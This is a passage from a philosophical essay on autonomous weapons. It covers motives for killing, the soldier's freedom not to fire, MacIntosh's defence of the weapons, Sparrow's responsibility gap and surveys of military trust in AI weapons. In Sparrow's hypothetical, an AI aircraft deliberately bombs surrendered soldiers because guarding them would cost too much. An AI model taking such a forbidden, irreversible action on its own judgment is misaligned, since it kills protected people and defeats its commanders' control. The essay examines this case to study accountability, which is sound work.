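0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × w

The robots' score is 0, so they score higher only if w is greater than 4, which means the hatred would have to be more than four times as bad as the good reason is good. Some people would accept that, but it isn't obvious.

In the case of the two lost men, the argument favours the soldier if he fired to protect his comrades, and favours the robot if the soldier fired to see what killing was like. Someone who saw only the two shots could not tell what the soldier's motive was. One could also say that the robot's shot had a reason, the one its commander had for posting it there. Young considers this possibility but does not think it justifies preferring soldiers.

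Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of why killing by robots seems wrong. They compare war to a contract in which soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. They argue that a machine can't understand this because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. On this view, the first lost man had accepted the risk of being shot by a soldier, but the second had never accepted that risk from a robot.

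They present the contract as an account of what many people feel, and don't expect it to convince sceptics. The contract also does little for the farmer, who never gave up his right not to be attacked by anyone.

### The freedom not to shoot

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) is less concerned with a soldier's motives for firing than with the soldier's freedom not to fire. He argues that human agency includes the ability to refuse an order, and that soldiers have often declined to shoot enemies they were allowed to kill. Once an autonomous weapon has selected someone, it will carry out its programming, so removing the human soldier from the moment of firing removes the last chance to revise the decision to kill.

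This is more about permissible killing than unlawful orders. The lost men had no right to be spared, but Leveringhaus thinks killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and that pity or mercy may lead a soldier to hold fire. The soldier at the first checkpoint might have noticed that the man was lost and told him to put his hands up.

But he did not, so his freedom did not help the man he killed. Its value is easier to see over many such encounters. If soldiers spare one lost enemy in ten, and robots with the same orders spare none, then ten more people would survive a hundred encounters with soldiers than with robots. A designer might achieve the same result by having the robot call on every lost soldier to surrender, but only if the designer had thought of it. The same freedom also allows a soldier to shoot someone he was told to spare.

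Leveringhaus grants that a bomber crew at 15,000 feet already has little opportunity to reconsider, although somebody still has to press the button. He also grants that saving enough lives could justify giving up the soldier's freedom, but thinks defenders of the weapons have to show that they would save those lives. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, take a firmer position and oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than people do.

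### The farmer's reply and MacIntosh's defence

The farmer might have little patience with this debate. Suppose he can take either of two roads to market, one guarded by soldiers who wrongly shoot three people a year and the other by robots that wrongly shoot one. If the same number of people use each road, he should take the one guarded by robots, and it would be odd to tell him that the other is better because the soldiers there kill for human reasons. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics in a similar spirit. He thinks nearly every critique of these weapons depends on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human.

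This is a strong reply to the argument about right reasons, at least where civilians are concerned. It is weaker against Roff and Danks. The farmer's figures are from last year, and the sentries may have a new commander next year, so the farmer has a practical reason to care about motives even if he doesn't value them for their own sake.

In *Fire and Forget* (2021), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends autonomous weapons more directly. He rejects the popular demand for "meaningful human control" over every killing. He would choose a good robot that kills only people who deserve it over a bad human who kills people who don't, and concludes that "meaningful moral control" is what matters.

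He also doubts that a person should always reconsider at the last moment. Someone who made a careful plan in an office may see the situation less clearly in the confusion of battle. If a weapon's owners can recall it by radio, an enemy might be able to hack it. Killing can also traumatise or coarsen the person who does it, so leaving a necessary killing to a machine may have a moral benefit. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes a related point about the moral burden that wars place on young adults.

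Some critics say that death by robot is an indignity. MacIntosh asks them to imagine a village that the Islamic State is about to overrun and whose only defence is an automatic gun. He thinks the villagers would be right to switch it on. Leveringhaus values the human freedom to show pity, but MacIntosh suggests that this freedom can make a human killer harder to face than a machine, because the victim knows that the killer could use it and won't.

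MacIntosh and Leveringhaus would disagree about the lost men. Suppose an officer decided in the morning that sentries should shoot anyone in enemy uniform who crossed a line, and expected some sentries to feel sorry for such people. MacIntosh holds that if a planner has already allowed for compassion, feeling it later is not a reason to reconsider. New facts, such as a sign that the man was about to surrender, would be a reason, and a good enough robot might detect them. Leveringhaus thinks the pity itself is worth keeping. The question between them is whether a soldier who feels pity at the last moment has noticed something the officer missed. Sometimes he has, and MacIntosh accepts that people can learn about morality from the act of killing. He replies that they can often learn it afterwards, by interviewing witnesses or studying film, but that would be too late to save the man who was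 shot.

MacIntosh's defence also explicitly assumes that the person who decides to use the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable goals and tries to respect the law of war. Carpenter's objection was about commanders who don't fit this description. In their case, "meaningful moral control" would have to come from somewhere other than the user, and a weapon that nobody can recall would make a criminal decision harder to undo.

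### Who answers for a robot's crime

Suppose a human sentry and a robot sentry each shoot a lost man who has raised his hands to surrender. Such a shooting is a war crime if a person commits it. An investigator can ask the soldier why he fired, a court can convict him, and the dead man's family can watch him try to explain himself. No explanation from the robot would satisfy them, and imprisoning it would be absurd.

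Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, builds an argument against autonomous weapons on a similar example. An aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. There is no targeting error. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

1. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer of the risk. Nor is it fair to blame them if the machine learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control, just as parents don't answer for what their grown children do.
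2. The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. But the machine chose its own target, and the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to punish the commander for the choice.
3. The machine can't be responsible unless somebody could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. If it could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would have lost its main reason for using machines.

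He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers don't fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame. He argues that using either is wrong because somebody must be responsible for each death in a war. If nobody is, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the law. A commander would be directly guilty only in rare cases, such as deliberately misusing the weapon to commit a crime. Punishing a programmer would usually be unreasonable, because the programmer might not have intended or even foreseen what the machine did.

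The usual reply is that the machine serves the purposes of the people who built and sent it, so they remain responsible. The Blog of the APA says that autonomous weapons "inherit their goals from us", and would assign liability to the operator in some cases and to a defence contractor in others. Leveringhaus thinks that Sparrow excuses commanders too readily, because they know the robot may do something unexpected and choose to impose that risk on everyone nearby, even if they don't know whom it will shoot or when. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also argues that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame.

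Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers partly supports this reply. Recruiting children under fifteen is a war crime under the Rome Statute, so the law punishes the adults who send them to fight for creating the danger, without holding them guilty of each killing. An officer who sends out a badly tested robot might similarly be guilty of recklessness even if nobody is guilty of murder.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. Suppose that 2,000 strangers approach a checkpoint each year, and that soldiers would wrongly kill an average of six of them, while a thoroughly tested robot would wrongly kill two. If an officer chooses the robot and two people die, their families may find that nobody did anything wrong. Sparrow is right that something is missing when nobody is to blame. But Müller's standard of due care would excuse accidents of this kind, and soldiers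 would be expected to kill four more people a year than the robot.

Soldiers are also less answerable in practice than in principle. Only Calley was convicted over My Lai. Leveringhaus points out that states can answer for deaths by paying compensation, whoever did the killing. The United States paid the families of Afghan civilians murdered by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, although he had left his base without permission and was acting against orders. Compensation can't replace a trial, but it doesn't require proof that the killer had a guilty mind, so states could also pay it for deaths caused by robots.

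Punishment is also meant to change behaviour. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers should build military robots able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A robot that corrected itself after a reprimand would be more useful than one that didn't, though its improvement might not satisfy a family that wanted justice. Engineers could also fix the fault themselves, and the threat of heavy damages would give their company a reason to look for it.

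Responsibility is easiest to assign when a crime was ordered. A general who orders robots to shoot prisoners is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it, and can't blame undisciplined troops. But nobody below the general has to decide whether to obey and risk trial, so the threat of prosecution can no longer lead anyone to refuse. The responsibility gap that concerns Sparrow appears mainly when a robot does something nobody ordered, and those are the violations that robots are supposed to reduce.

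### Surveys of acceptance and trust

Trustworthiness is a quality that someone has, while trust is other people's attitude towards them. Surveys measure only trust, which can be misplaced or wrongly withheld. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a system that had misidentified a friendly aircraft, and a frightened villager may distrust a soldier who would never harm him.

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports an early survey by Arkin's laboratory, based on 430 sufficiently complete responses to an online questionnaire. Respondents rated how far they agreed that it was acceptable to use human soldiers, robots under a soldier's control, and autonomous robots in six roles. The table shows the percentages who agreed or strongly agreed.

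| Role | Human soldier | Robot under human control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |

Acceptance fell as control passed from humans to machines, and fell most where the machines would face civilians. Moshkina and Arkin suggest the same explanation. Only 21% of the general public accepted autonomous robots for crowd control, compared with 43% of people with policymaking experience. These figures may overstate acceptance, because respondents were told that autonomous robots would operate under the same rules of engagement as soldiers.

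The participants had volunteered, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. The data are also nearly twenty years old. And people can accept a weapon without trusting it, for example if they think an unreliable robot would still save soldiers' lives.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI weapons. The US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the features of an AI weapon varied at random, and rated their trust from 1 to 5. The survey produced more than 800 ratings, but from a small sample that doesn't represent the US military. Lushenko described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

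The officers' trust fell sharply when a machine was both autonomous and lethal. It rose when humans supervised the machine, when it rarely misidentified targets, and when its use followed international law. The officers wanted oversight even when Lushenko told them that China or Russia was adopting similar weapons. One officer shared Sparrow's worry and wanted precision above 95% from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

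In November 2023 Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 cadets training to become officers. They trusted the machines more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially if those machines contributed most to the mission. A misidentified target may be a civilian, so the cadets' greater trust could put civilians at more risk. Lushenko says earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers described attitudes towards AI but could not show what caused them.

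He also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. If the findings are right, having a person in control isn't always enough for trust, because a drone also has a human pilot with human motives. The troops may have wanted a pilot who was nearby and shared some of the danger.

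Lushenko defines trust as believing that a new weapon will perform as expected, which is closer to what Baier called reliance. The officers he surveyed seem to have wanted more, since they also cared about the law and civilian deaths. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the weapon saved at least as many American soldiers. The farmer would probably not agree to that. Neither survey set out to recruit people living where an army might post the robots.

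*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines how British, American and Australian military documents use the word "trust". It argues that they treat trust as something armies must build so that people will adopt the technology, and that this draws attention away from whom the weapons will be used against and why. Better sensors and more training with the unit might well raise the scores in a survey like Lushenko's, regardless of whether the army meant to guard the farmer's village or empty it.
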